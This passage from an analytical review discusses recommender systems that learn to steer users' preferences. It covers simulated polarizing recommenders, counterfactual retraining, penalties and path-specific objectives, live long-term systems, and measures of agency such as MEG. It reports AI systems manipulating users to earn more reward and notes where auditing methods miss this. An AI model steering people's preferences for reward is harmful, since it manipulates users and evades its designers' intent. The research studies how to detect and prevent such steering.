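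The policy showed the centrist user mostly centrist posts, which they already liked. The simulation has no polarizing rule for centrists, so this user serves as a control, and the policy steered only the users it could change. Kasirzadeh and Evans found the same three stages with four types of user absent from training, and repeated training runs led to much the same policy.

Steering earned surprisingly little more than a simple comparison policy, which picked sources at random for the first third of the episode and then always used the source with the best click rate so far. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training settled on the steering policy even though a safer one did about as well. The comparison is imperfect, however, because about three of the ten random posts would come from the opposing side and also polarize the user a little.

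### When tampering is learnable and when a system exploits it

Kasirzadeh and Evans call this behaviour user tampering. They define it as learnable if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user's preferences, which requires both the path in the diagram and some change in preferences that would raise expected reward. Despite the word "learnable", the definition does not depend on what a particular algorithm could learn. It therefore corresponds to an incentive that is present, but not necessarily revealed, in Krueger and colleagues' sense.

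A recommender exploits tampering if its policy π differs somewhere from π′, the policy that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on later preferences:

π(s) ≠ π′(s) for at least one state s

Training the second policy and comparing it with the first is called counterfactual retraining. It lets an experiment answer a question about purpose without a theory of the model's internals or a judgment about which preferences are good. If a recommender polarizes people only by accident, the second policy would make the same recommendations, and the recommender passes the test. If training favoured those recommendations because of their effect on preferences, the two policies should differ.

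The test is hard to run because the tester must repeat the training with the same algorithm, settings and amount of data, but in an environment where recommendations don't affect users' preferences. Users must otherwise behave as before, including changing their minds for outside reasons. Real people can't be made to behave this way, so the second run has to use a simulator or a model of users, and an error in that model could be mistaken for steering.

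Because of chance, two ordinary training runs of a large recommender will rarely produce identical policies, so the definition, taken literally, would apply to nearly all of them. A workable version would involve repeating both kinds of training several times and checking whether policies differ more between the two worlds than within each.

Even a reliable difference does not prove harm. A chess site might learn to show beginners easy videos because they create an interest in harder ones. If videos couldn't create interests, there would be no reason to do this, so the site would count as exploiting tampering even if nobody objected.

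Kasirzadeh and Evans did not train π′. They inferred exploitation from the three stages and the centrist exception. That inference seems safe in a simulation this small. If posts could not change a strong left user, the best policy would not spend a quarter of the episode on a source with a 10 percent click rate after identifying the user.

### Forecasting what a new recommender will do to its users

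Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to predict a recommender's effect on preferences before its launch. Their method learns from logs of the lists that users saw and the items they chose:

1. A neural network reads a user's history and estimates their current preferences. Logs don't contain preferences, so the researchers assume a formula that turns preferences into choices, and they train the network until the choices it implies match the recorded ones.
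2. The new recommender produces the next list for that user, and the network's estimate gives a simulated choice.
3. The simulated choice joins the history, and the process repeats.

Running this for many users gives a forecast of how a population's preferences would develop under a recommender that nobody has yet used.

People's tastes also change without a recommender, so Carroll and colleagues used two baselines. The first is the user's initial preferences, which is crude because any new interest counts as suspect. The second is what they call natural preference shift, the change that would occur if the user received random recommendations. The random feed is a practical substitute for their ideal comparison, a user who could see and weigh everything on offer.

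The experiment used simulated users whose preferences are directions on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. Users with preferences around 80 or 270 degrees choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement by shifting users' preferences toward those directions. The recommender trained for long-term reward moved most users' preferences to one region, and a myopic recommender had a weaker effect of the same kind.

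The researchers scored the items users chose against three sets of preferences: those users had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed under a random feed. The penalized versions add the second and third scores to the training objective, with the same weight as the first.

| Preferences used for scoring | Myopic | Long-term | Myopic, penalized | Long-term, penalized |
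|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Long-term training without the penalty produced the most engagement, but users ended up choosing things their earlier selves would have valued at about zero. The myopic recommender also changed preferences. The difference between the first two columns is better evidence of steering than either shift alone, because those two recommenders faced the same users and differed in how far ahead they counted results.

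With the penalty, the long-term recommender did far better by the other two standards. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30 percent, though Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight. Companies launch new versions for gains of a fraction of a percent, so few would accept a loss that large.

These scores rely on the simulated users' true preferences, which no platform could observe. Estimates from the learned network still ranked the penalized recommender above the unpenalized one, but they overestimated the unpenalized recommender's score under random-feed preferences, giving 2.05 when the true value was −1.09. The method can therefore identify the better of two very different recommenders and still falsely reassure an auditor who examines only one.

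### Taking the path out of the objective

A penalty discourages certain changes in users but leaves the path in place. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose to stop giving credit for anything that travels along it. Designers first name the parts of the environment that are delicate, meaning hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. Training then scores each action a as follows:

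score of a = utility of a, with the delicate variable as it would be after a default action

If preferences are the delicate variable, a recommendation still earns credit for suiting the user but none for changing them.

In a toy example, an agent is fetching an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them in. If the designers mark the person's position as delicate, pushing gains nothing and the agent goes the long way. If the person ends up in the river by accident, this agent takes the short way, so it still responds to the person's position even though it has no reason to change it.

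The designers also have to estimate how the delicate variable would have developed. They can simulate a policy they trust, apply a rule for how the variable usually changes, or freeze it at its present value. Everitt and colleagues' earlier proposal to reward predicted instead of actual clicks freezes the variable, and researchers dispute whether the proposal works. Experiments generally can't show how the variable would have developed beyond a single step, because nobody can observe both a user's clicks after one post and the preferences the same user would have had after a different post.

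Farquhar and colleagues tried all three estimates on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, treating readers' interests as the delicate variable. Interests drifted more slowly, and accuracy barely fell. Readers' loyalty, which the researchers had not marked as delicate, changed as before. Interests still drifted because the site's rules make them drift, and even random recommendations caused some change. Removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the side effects it has no incentive to cause are also harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this property stability and admit that it is hard to prove.

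The method protects only what the designers list. If they list political opinions but forget mood and sleep, the incentive to influence mood and sleep remains. The method could still help with detection, because training with the path removed is roughly equivalent to training in a world where recommendations don't affect preferences, and so could produce the π′ that counterfactual retraining needs.

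### The assumptions about users

Each of these simulations contains a rule that lets the recommender earn more reward by steering users' preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarizing rule into theirs, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setup in which a long-term recommender would act on its incentive to steer. A critic can fairly object that the researchers built in the effect they found.

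The researchers did not program the plan itself, however. Kasirzadeh and Evans's code specifies only how opposing posts affect partisans. From this, Q-learning produced a strategy that profiles users, then gets low reward for a while, and then gets higher reward. The simulations are therefore good evidence about what long-term training does when users can be steered, but almost no evidence about how often real users can be.

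The details of the plan also depend on the assumed rule for how users change. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) describes another common assumption, biased assimilation, in which people move towards beliefs close to those they already hold. If users changed this way, showing partisans content from the other side might achieve little, and a high-reward plan would have to be different.

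Fitting simulated users to real data partly answers the objection. In *Understanding or Manipulation*, Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) built four test environments, two with hand-written rules and two with user behaviour learned from data. Each simulated user rates every item before being influenced by a recommender. The researchers then measure what share of later clicks goes to the items the user originally favoured. Algorithms that got more clicks tended to get a smaller share of them on these items. The 2024 journal version concludes more cautiously that a high click rate does not necessarily reflect a better understanding of what users first wanted.

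Some of this influence did not require training for long-term reward. Algorithms that arrange a whole list at once exploited people's tendency to choose an item after seeing similar but worse ones. Zhu and colleagues also found that recommenders tended to be more manipulative when their training data had been collected by a more manipulative recommender. This could matter in any pipeline that learns from its own logs.

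A simulator fitted to logs is most reliable in situations that appear in those logs, but a policy that steers users' preferences may earn more reward in unusual ones. Only field studies can establish how real users respond.

### Long-term reward in live recommenders

The path through later preferences does exist in some live recommenders. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) reports a test on YouTube of a ranking score that estimated engagement over a number of days, in place of a myopic one. YouTube later launched a different long-term system on its watch page, home page and Shorts. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, explain that it orders videos by

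p(click) / (p(click) + p(leave)) × lift

where p(leave) is the chance that the user abandons the list on reaching a video. Lift is the future satisfaction that YouTube expects if the user clicks on the video, minus what it expects if they abandon the list. The system learns lift from what users did over the past few days. If a video leads to more satisfied viewing by changing someone's interests, it can earn the same credit as one that suits the interests they already had.

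One of Wu and colleagues' tests shows that the scope of the reward affects the recommender's behaviour. When they set the value of leaving the list to zero, the system became better at keeping people on the watch page. Satisfaction from that page's recommendations rose by 0.2 percent, but satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46 percent.

Kuaishou's retention system, described in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023), is the closest published match to the simulations. It is rewarded for shortening the time until a user next opens the app, with additional rewards for watch time and interactions. The discount factor between visits is 0.95, so a return twenty visits ahead still counts about 36 percent as much as an immediate one. Changing users' habits is an explicit goal, since the stated objective is for users to come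 back sooner, but the designers left open how the system achieves this.

In a live comparison with an ordinary search for ranking weights, the system's advantage in how often people opened the app grew for about 100 days and then levelled off at 0.45 percent. Cai and colleagues attribute the growth to continued training, but slowly changing habits could produce a similar curve, and the published figures do not separate the two explanations. In a simulator built from short-video logs, users returned after an average of 1.961 days with a basic version that counted future visits and 2.001 days with one that counted only the next return, a difference of about 2 percent.

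A newer Kuaishou system estimates the lasting value of the relationship between a user and a video's author. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that the system raised weekly retention by 0.021 percent in a test on a fifth of users.

Meta appears to make more limited use of reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues list it among the companies that combine predictions with a hand-designed formula and tune the formula's weights by automatic search. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a Meta bidding system in which the learner only adjusts the parameters of an existing controller. The survey finds that production systems generally confine reinforcement learning to a narrow component in this way.

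Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 aims for long-term results but optimizes over short horizons. *RecoMind* (2025) optimizes only within a session. In a test on a video platform with 40 million users, it raised the number of videos watched by 8.85 percent over a policy that optimized one step at a time. *OneMall* (2026), a shopping system related to Kuaishou's OneRec, rewards each generated item based on another model's predictions of clicks and purchases.

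Pinterest rewards its recommender for behaviour within a session that predicts whether a user will return. According to *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), Pinterest uses this method in its home feed, related pins, search and notifications. The reward arrives early, but engineers chose it because it is linked to later behaviour, so it may restore some of the incentive that a short horizon removes. Outcome-based approval had a similar effect in the *MONA* experiments. Spotify models habits more explicitly. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a model, used in several parts of the app, that forecasts how strong a listening habit a recommendation will lead to.

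| System | What the learner chooses | Reward | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Evans, simulation | The source of each post | Clicks | 30 posts |
| YouTube, Wu and colleagues | The order of videos | Satisfaction with watched videos | A few days |
| Kuaishou, Cai and colleagues | Eight ranking weights | Early return, watch time, interactions | Many visits |
| *RecoMind* | The top videos | Engagement | One session |
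| *OneMall* | Products and other items | Predicted clicks and purchases | One item |

The deployed learners are more constrained than the simulated one. Kuaishou's eight weights cannot single out posts from the opposing political side, although a higher weight on predicted comments could make someone's feed more argumentative. YouTube's ranking model has only about 10,000 parameters, but this is only somewhat reassuring because Kasirzadeh and Evans's learner carried out its three stages using only six counts. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Cai and colleagues report whether users' interests changed, or compare their policy with one trained in a setting where interests could not change.

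Meta has meanwhile given an outer loop more freedom. *CORAL* (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent that repeatedly changes the settings of a live recommender. In each cycle, the agent examines current signals, consults a record of its earlier changes and their measured effects, and makes a new change within a fixed operating budget. Unlike an ordinary hyperparameter search, it can reason about why a past change worked. If a change raised the measured outcome by altering users' habits, the record would include that success, and the agent could use it to choose its next change.

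## Can behaviour alone tell an agent from a mechanical device?

Behaviour alone can show which description of a system predicts it better, but only after an observer has decided which goals and mechanisms to consider and where to draw the system's boundary. In the simulations of long-term recommenders, the researchers knew the system's reward and how its users could change. Someone outside a company usually sees only the system's inputs and outputs, such as a user's clicks and the posts shown next. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how much an observer can establish from such a record.

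### Three ways to predict a system

The philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the idea behind most of this work in *Intentional Systems* (1971). *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, an observer uses the thing's material make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, the observer ignores the physics and assumes that the thing will work as designed. Most people, for example, can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

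The intentional stance works well for people and chess computers. Dennett also applies it to thermostats and to lightning, which an electrician told him "wants" to find the best way to ground. He counts something as a believer only if the stance reliably predicts a lot of its behaviour. He holds that beliefs are objective, but that an observer can confirm them only by checking how well the stance predicts behaviour.

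All three stances can be applied to a recommender. A technician fixing an overheating server takes the physical stance. Someone who reads X's code and works out that a post will rank much lower if the system predicts a high chance that the user will block its author takes the design stance. A user who complains that the feed wants to keep them up at night takes the intentional stance, and the complaint is informative only if it helps predict what the feed will show.

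### A probability that something is an agent

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the comparison between the physical and intentional stances into a calculation, leaving out the design stance. An observer watches a system receive an input and return an output at each time step. A device is a rule that gives the probability of each output from the inputs and outputs so far. To describe the system as an agent, the observer names a goal, works out which actions would best serve it, and expects the system to choose those actions most of the time.

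The observer doesn't know which rule or which goal is the right one, and so averages over many of each. Let D be the average probability that the device rules give to the observed outputs, and let A be the average probability that the goals give to them. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent, given the behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Agents make mistakes, so each modelled agent takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. The observer doesn't know ε either, and gives every value from 0 to 1 equal weight.

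Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a walled grid containing four coloured balloons. Each device rule depends only on the kind of cell ahead and the triangle's last move. These combine into 24 situations with four possible moves in each, which gives more than 100 trillion possible rules before allowing for errors. The agents have four possible goals, one for each balloon.

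For example, suppose the triangle is already facing right and takes ten steps to the right through empty cells towards the red balloon, with the other balloons behind it. The average probability of this sequence is 1/286 under the device rules and 1/11 under the red-balloon goal. That goal has a weight of 1/4, so A is about 1/44. The probability that the triangle is an agent is then 87 percent.

This seems high for a triangle that merely kept going, and it results from how the two kinds of model allow for error. An agent has a single error rate, while a device rule can give each of the four moves any probability. If each device rule instead had one favoured move per situation and a single error rate, D would also be about 1/44 and the answer would be 50 percent.

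| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device | Very high |
| Changed balloons midway, with goal switching allowed | Agent | About 700 trillion to 1 |
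| Changed balloons midway, with one fixed goal | Device | About a trillion to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The triangle that took a slow route still looks like an agent because the balloon was hard to reach, and few simple reactions would have led the triangle to it. The triangle that changed balloons followed a single path, but the verdict on it reversed when the list of possible agents included ones that could switch goals. An auditor who left the right kind of agent off the list could therefore be extremely confident and wrong.

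The verdict on random movement is also misleading because guessing each move with probability 1/4 would have predicted the path slightly better than either set of models did. The device rules were favoured only because their predictions were less poor than those of the other set. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a later score, includes a comparison with chance.

In principle, the observer could treat every computer program as a possible device description and give shorter programs more weight. But one such program takes a goal and computes the best action, so an agent description could never score higher than the device descriptions by more than a fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing devices for computing time. Agents would not be penalized for the time they spend planning, so everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they propose a heavier penalty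 on complicated goals. They call the resulting probability subjective because it depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases.

A ranking model would probably count as an agent, because listing its many parameters would take far longer than stating its goal, such as showing each user the post they are most likely to click. Orseau and colleagues make a similar point about the policy network in AlphaGo, a Go-playing program. The network only reacts to the position on the board, but listing its weights takes far longer than stating the goal of winning. Classifying the ranking model as an agent would not be evidence of steering, because its designers chose that goal.

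Comparing goals with one another would be more useful. The method gives each goal its own probability, so an auditor could weigh "get a click now" against "make this user easier to predict". But to score the second goal, the auditor has to know which posts would best achieve it, which requires a model of how users change.

### A rock that fits a pipe

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise two objections to the method. The first concerns systems with few possible behaviours. If a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, the description of its policy is already so short that naming a goal can't shorten it. If there is one possible goal for each option, observing a single choice leaves the probability of agency at 50 percent. A filter that handles varied posts is easier to assess, because the full list of what it blocks may be much longer than a description of its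 goal.

The second objection is that a system can be optimal by accident. A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe is ideal for reducing the flow of water, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Orseau and colleagues' method uses only what a system actually does, so it can't take into account what the system would do in other circumstances.

The method might not misclassify a rock as an agent, since "stays where it is" is also a short description. The objection is stronger when the accidental behaviour is complicated. Suppose a video service adopts several hundred ranking rules from another site, and by luck they produce the order that brings the most viewers back. The goal of bringing viewers back would then be a far shorter description than the rules. The method would favour describing the rules as an agent, although nobody selected them for that effect and they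 would stay in place if viewers' habits changed. Kenton and colleagues instead define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions had different effects. Establishing that a system would do so usually takes an experiment.

### Treating a system as if it were an agent

Another group of researchers studies what it means to treat a system as if it were an agent, without deciding whether it is one. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) start with beliefs, looking for a map that assigns each internal state of a system a set of probabilities about the outside world. The map is consistent if, after every input, it assigns the system's new state the probabilities that Bayes' rule would derive from the old ones and that input.

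Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, added goals by interpreting some systems as solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, an agent can't see the true state of the world, but it receives signals about that state and earns rewards that depend on the state and the agent's actions. Biehl and Virgo interpret a system as solving a POMDP if its internal states can stand for properly updated beliefs and it always takes the best action given those beliefs.

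The example is a machine whose whole internal state is a number m between 0 and 1. It takes action 1 if m is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. In the matching decision problem, the world is in state A or state B, and m stands for the probability of A. If m is 0, the machine takes action 1, which makes A and B equally likely. A signal then appears with probability 1/5 in A and 3/5 in B. If the machine receives that signal, Bayes' rule puts the probability of A at 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25, and the machine's update formula also moves m from 0 to 0.25.

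The two world states and the rewards are part of the interpretation and need not exist outside it. The attributed beliefs must be consistent but can be false. Under this approach, the numbers a recommender uses to summarize a user's history might count as beliefs about the user's interests, even if they were badly wrong. An auditor would need access to those numbers to check.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, return to external behaviour. They represent the beliefs and goal attributed to a system together, as an imagined environment in which the system may or may not succeed. This description is permissible if the system's policy gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once in that environment. They prove that a policy is the only optimal one for some imagined environment exactly when it is deterministic (involves no randomness).

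Half of the proof is simple. For any deterministic policy, there is a possible environment where a single departure from it makes success impossible, so the policy is the only optimal one. A feed that always shows the newest post first is therefore rational for a system that "believes" any other order would make success impossible. A random policy can't be the only optimal one, because if it is optimal, so are the deterministic policies it mixes. But it still has permissible descriptions, such as one with an environment where its actions don't affect success.

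Every deterministic system is optimal for something, so an observer can't identify agents by some special feature of their behaviour. McGregor and colleagues call this a no-go theorem in a sense. In the mathematical companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), they question whether anyone can separate agents from non-agents in the way that Orseau and colleagues propose, even in principle.

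The same freedom makes steering harder to detect. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender showed left-wing users many right-wing posts that they seldom clicked. An observer could say that it wanted more clicks later and expected these posts to make the users more partisan. An observer could equally well say that it wanted clicks immediately and wrongly believed that these users liked right-wing posts. Dennett's version of the stance favours the first reading. He tells observers to attribute to a system the relevant truths that its experience has made available, and this recommender's inputs included a count of how rarely the users clicked.

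The theorem is less damaging to Orseau and colleagues' method than it first appears. Their grid world allows only four goals, and avoiding ruin by making exactly these moves isn't one of them. If the observer allowed that goal, stating it would take about as long as listing the moves, so this description would have no advantage over describing the system as a device. The theorem guarantees that some goal will fit, but an auditor needs to find one that can be stated briefly. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet provide a way to tell which descriptions are more natural. They suspect that describing a real agent as avoiding ruin in this way will rarely help to explain it, and that limits on memory and computing power may provide a way to rank the alternative descriptions.

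### Dependence on a frame of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every measurement of agency is relative to a frame of reference, by which they mean commitments the observer makes beforehand. They start from four conditions for agency and argue that each requires such a commitment:

1. An agent has a boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. In software, the boundary of a learning system could take in its whole neural network or only the last few layers, and properties such as the best policy can change with that choice.
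2. It is the source of its own actions. A bird flaps its own wings, whereas a wall falls because a wrecking ball hits it. In a causal model, the answer depends on which variables the modeller includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge about their own method.
3. It has a goal. An observer can say that a broken thermostat, stuck at 20 degrees, has the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees. A reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour at all, so the observer needs some rule about which goals are meaningful.
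4. It adapts. A fixed policy adapts in the sense that it responds differently to different inputs, but it also never changes, because the same input always gets the same response.

Abel and colleagues make a philosophical argument and leave the formal definition of a frame and the proof to later work. They show convincingly that an observer has to make choices, but they give less support for calling those choices arbitrary, since some may lead to much better predictions than others. They themselves suggest predictive power as one way to choose a frame, and treat the choice as an open question.

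The measures of agency in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) depend on what the observer counts as an object and how far ahead they look, but they allow comparisons between systems when those choices match. A car's speed likewise depends on what it is measured against, but police can enforce a speed limit because everyone measures against the road. In *A Matter of Time*, Amahury J. (2026) also wants claims about agency to name a scale and be open to refutation. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) stays closer to Dennett and argues that if treating a system as an agent is useful for explaining it, this is good evidence that it is one.

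These replies still allow a modest test, in which an auditor fixes the boundary, the candidate goals and the error model in advance, then checks which description best predicts choices the system has not yet made. The ruin story fails this test because, although it fits any past record, nobody can derive the next action from it without already knowing the policy.

### Comparing with a known agent, or with a known mechanism

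An observer could also use a trained agent as the standard instead of a general definition. In *Artificial Empathy*, Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026) draw on the psychological theory that people understand others by imagining themselves in their place. They trained one agent to collect food on a 15-by-15 grid and used its networks as the starting point for an observing system. This system watched a second agent, trained to reach the lower-left edge, alongside a decoy that moved at random. It learned to predict what would happen next on the assumption that an agent was choosing the moves, with a penalty if its parameters drifted too far from the food collector's.

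The observing system then played the edge game itself. Over five runs, it did far better than a random walk after 35 episodes and came close to the agent it had watched. Kuhn and colleagues infer that it had implicitly distinguished the agent from the decoy, but they did not have it classify either one. A random walk is also an easy decoy, and a device that follows walls would be a harder test. The researchers chose a food collector built like the agent they wanted to detect, and did not test much less similar pairs, such as a food collector and a recommender that steers people over months.

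Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, think behaviour is the wrong place to start. The best poker player can lose through bad luck, and very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. They sort systems into three classes by how they process information. Class I systems react without memory. Class II systems have a memory but process information by a fixed rule. In Class III systems, the rule itself changes as a result of what the system does:

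response now = current rule applied to the input, plus noise

next rule = current rule, updated in light of the response

Kagan and colleagues argue that only Class III systems can be agents, though belonging to the class isn't enough. They simulated one device from each of the three classes: a thermostat switch, a memristor (a circuit component whose resistance depends on its past inputs) and a memristor that adjusts its own sensitivity. They fed each a regular wave and plotted output against input. The thermostat switch stayed on two fixed lines, the ordinary memristor retraced one loop, and the adaptive memristor's loop slowly drifted. The simulations illustrate the classes clearly, but they provide no evidence that agents must belong to Class III, because the researchers built each device to fit its class.

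Kagan and colleagues also reject frame-dependence, because it makes agency a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system. But their own classification seems to depend on how the observer describes the system. They list on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although both names mean the same kind of control. An outside timer determines when their simulated thermostat switches, whatever its input, so a model that included the room's temperature might well belong to a different class.

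### Where a recommender begins and ends

Whether a recommender counts as an agent can depend on whether the system is taken to include its training process. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermostat whose heater starts cooling the room instead of warming it. The thermostat carries on as before, so it isn't an agent by their definition. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, they generally count the process that trains a policy as an agent, but not the finished policy.

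Suppose X's users used to like a certain kind of post but begin to block the people who write it. The table shows what would happen within three possible boundaries.

| What counts as the system | Response to the change | Agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition? |
|---|---|---|
| One trained ranking model | Its rule for turning a user's history into predictions stays the same | No |
| The model and its retraining | New data teach the model to predict more blocks, and such posts sink | Yes, over the span of one item |
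| The whole company | Staff may also change the weights, the filters or the objective | Yes, with many goals over many periods |

The methods disagree when the boundary is drawn most narrowly, around the trained ranking model alone. Orseau and colleagues' calculation would probably favour treating it as an agent, because its goal is shorter to describe than its mechanism. Kagan and colleagues would exclude it, since its rule is fixed. The model together with its retraining would meet their condition, because its outputs help produce the data that later change its rule.

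If the system is defined broadly enough to include the whole company, it almost always counts as an agent, because a company contains people who pursue goals. For example, when Kuaishou's engineers lowered the reward for videos from content farms, they intervened on the recommender from outside, but if the system is the whole company, it was correcting itself.

The most useful boundary for finding unintended optimization probably includes automated training and tuning but excludes the people who set the objectives. A narrower boundary would miss any selection for steering that happens between versions of a model. A wider one would mix the pipeline's behaviour with the human intentions used to judge whether its optimization is unintended. Decisions to launch a new version are hard to place because people make them based on automated tests. Meta's *CORAL*, in which a language-model agent changes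 a live recommender's settings, moves some of those decisions inside the boundary.

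## How much goal-directedness does a system's behaviour show?

The most fully developed measure of goal-directedness is based on how much a goal helps to predict a system's behaviour. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned Dennett's intentional stance into a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which is how much better than chance a utility function predicts the system's choices. A goal's score doesn't depend on which other goals and mechanisms the observer considers, unlike the probabilities in Orseau and colleagues' method.

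### A mouse that usually finds the cheese

MacDermott and colleagues use a mouse as an example to explain the calculation. A piece of cheese is equally likely to be on the mouse's left or right, and the mouse sees where it is before choosing a direction. Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. If getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1, the mouse's expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

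A goal doesn't predict any particular behaviour by itself, because a mouse can pursue cheese well or badly. The calculation therefore allows for every level of competence:

1. For each expected utility the mouse could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves exactly that much.
2. Among these policies, choose the one that best predicts what the mouse really does.
3. Subtract the accuracy of guessing each option with equal probability.

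Choosing the most random policy avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and its competence. A mouse that always found the cheese when it was on the left, but only 60 percent of the time when it was on the right, would also have an expected utility of 0.6. But wanting cheese gives no reason to treat left and right differently, so the calculation uses the policy in which the mouse goes to the cheese 80 percent of the time on both sides.

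For a single decision, all the policies in step 1 have the form

probability of option d = exp(β × utility of d) / sum of exp(β × utility) over all options

where β is a rationality parameter. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β rises the better option becomes more likely. The policy that best predicts this mouse has β = ln 2, or about 0.69.

Accuracy here is the average logarithm of the probability given to the mouse's choice. For the best-predicting policy this is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, and for even guessing it is ln ½ = −0.69. The score is the gain over even guessing, 0.19 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that goes 60 percent of the time scores 0.02. Gains add up over repeated trials, so after ten trials the 80 percent mouse has typically produced a record about seven times as probable under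 the cheese goal as under coin-flipping.

A mouse that avoids the cheese 80 percent of the time also scores 0.19, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely it is that the performance was an accident. They mention the option of giving a negative score to any policy that does worse than chance.

### Scale, influence and the number of options

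Multiplying a utility function by any nonzero number, or adding a constant to it, leaves MEG unchanged. This matters because the units of utility are arbitrary. If β were fixed at 1, doubling the value of cheese would improve the predictive accuracy for a perfect mouse from −0.13 to −0.018, even though the mouse's behaviour and goal stayed the same. MEG searches over all values of β, so when the utility doubles, β halves and the resulting policy is the same.

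The score is also zero for any outcome the system can't affect. If the mouse's moves make no difference to whether it gets cheese, every policy has the same expected utility. The most random of these policies is even guessing, which is also the baseline, so there is no gain to measure. An auditor therefore can't use this method to show that a feed is directed towards tomorrow's weather, however closely its posts track the forecast.

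The maximum score rises with the number of options, because choosing the best of many is stronger evidence than choosing the better of two. A feed that picks one post from 1,700 candidates could score up to 7.4 nats per choice. Raw scores are therefore not directly comparable between systems with different numbers of options.

### Goals that the auditor can't name

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of someone who suspects a content recommender of influencing users' preferences but doesn't know in which direction. For such cases, they define a version of MEG that searches a class of utility functions and reports the highest score. The auditor can specify only the target variables, such as the user's interests a week later, and search over every utility function of those variables. When a neural network represents the utility functions, the search can miss the best one, so the result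 is a lower bound on the highest score.

They also prove a theorem about what they call pseudo-terminal goals. Suppose today's posts are related to next month's visits only through the user's state tomorrow. Then the feed must score at least as high for some utility function of tomorrow's state as for any utility function of next month's visits. The proof gives each state a utility equal to the average utility of the visits that follow from it. Every policy then has the same expected utility under both utility functions, so any policy that predicts the feed's choices from next month's visits is also available when predicting them from tomorrow's state.

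An auditor can therefore find evidence of long-term optimization without waiting a month. But the theorem applies only if the measured state captures every link between the posts and the later visits. A survey of interests wouldn't be enough if the posts also changed the user's sleeping habits, or if something in the user's past affected both today's posts and next month's visits independently of those interests.

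### Walking beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right. It gains 10 points per step at the goal, loses 10 on the cliff along the top row, and loses 1 on every other square. Wind pushes the agent up an extra square 30% of the time. The researchers scored the best policies for goals of one to four squares, and policies with some moves replaced by random ones.

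| Policy | MEG for the true reward | MEG with the utility unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal of 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal of 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, goal of 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, goal of 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| 10 percent random moves | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 50 percent random moves | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90 percent random moves | 0.008 | 0.091 |

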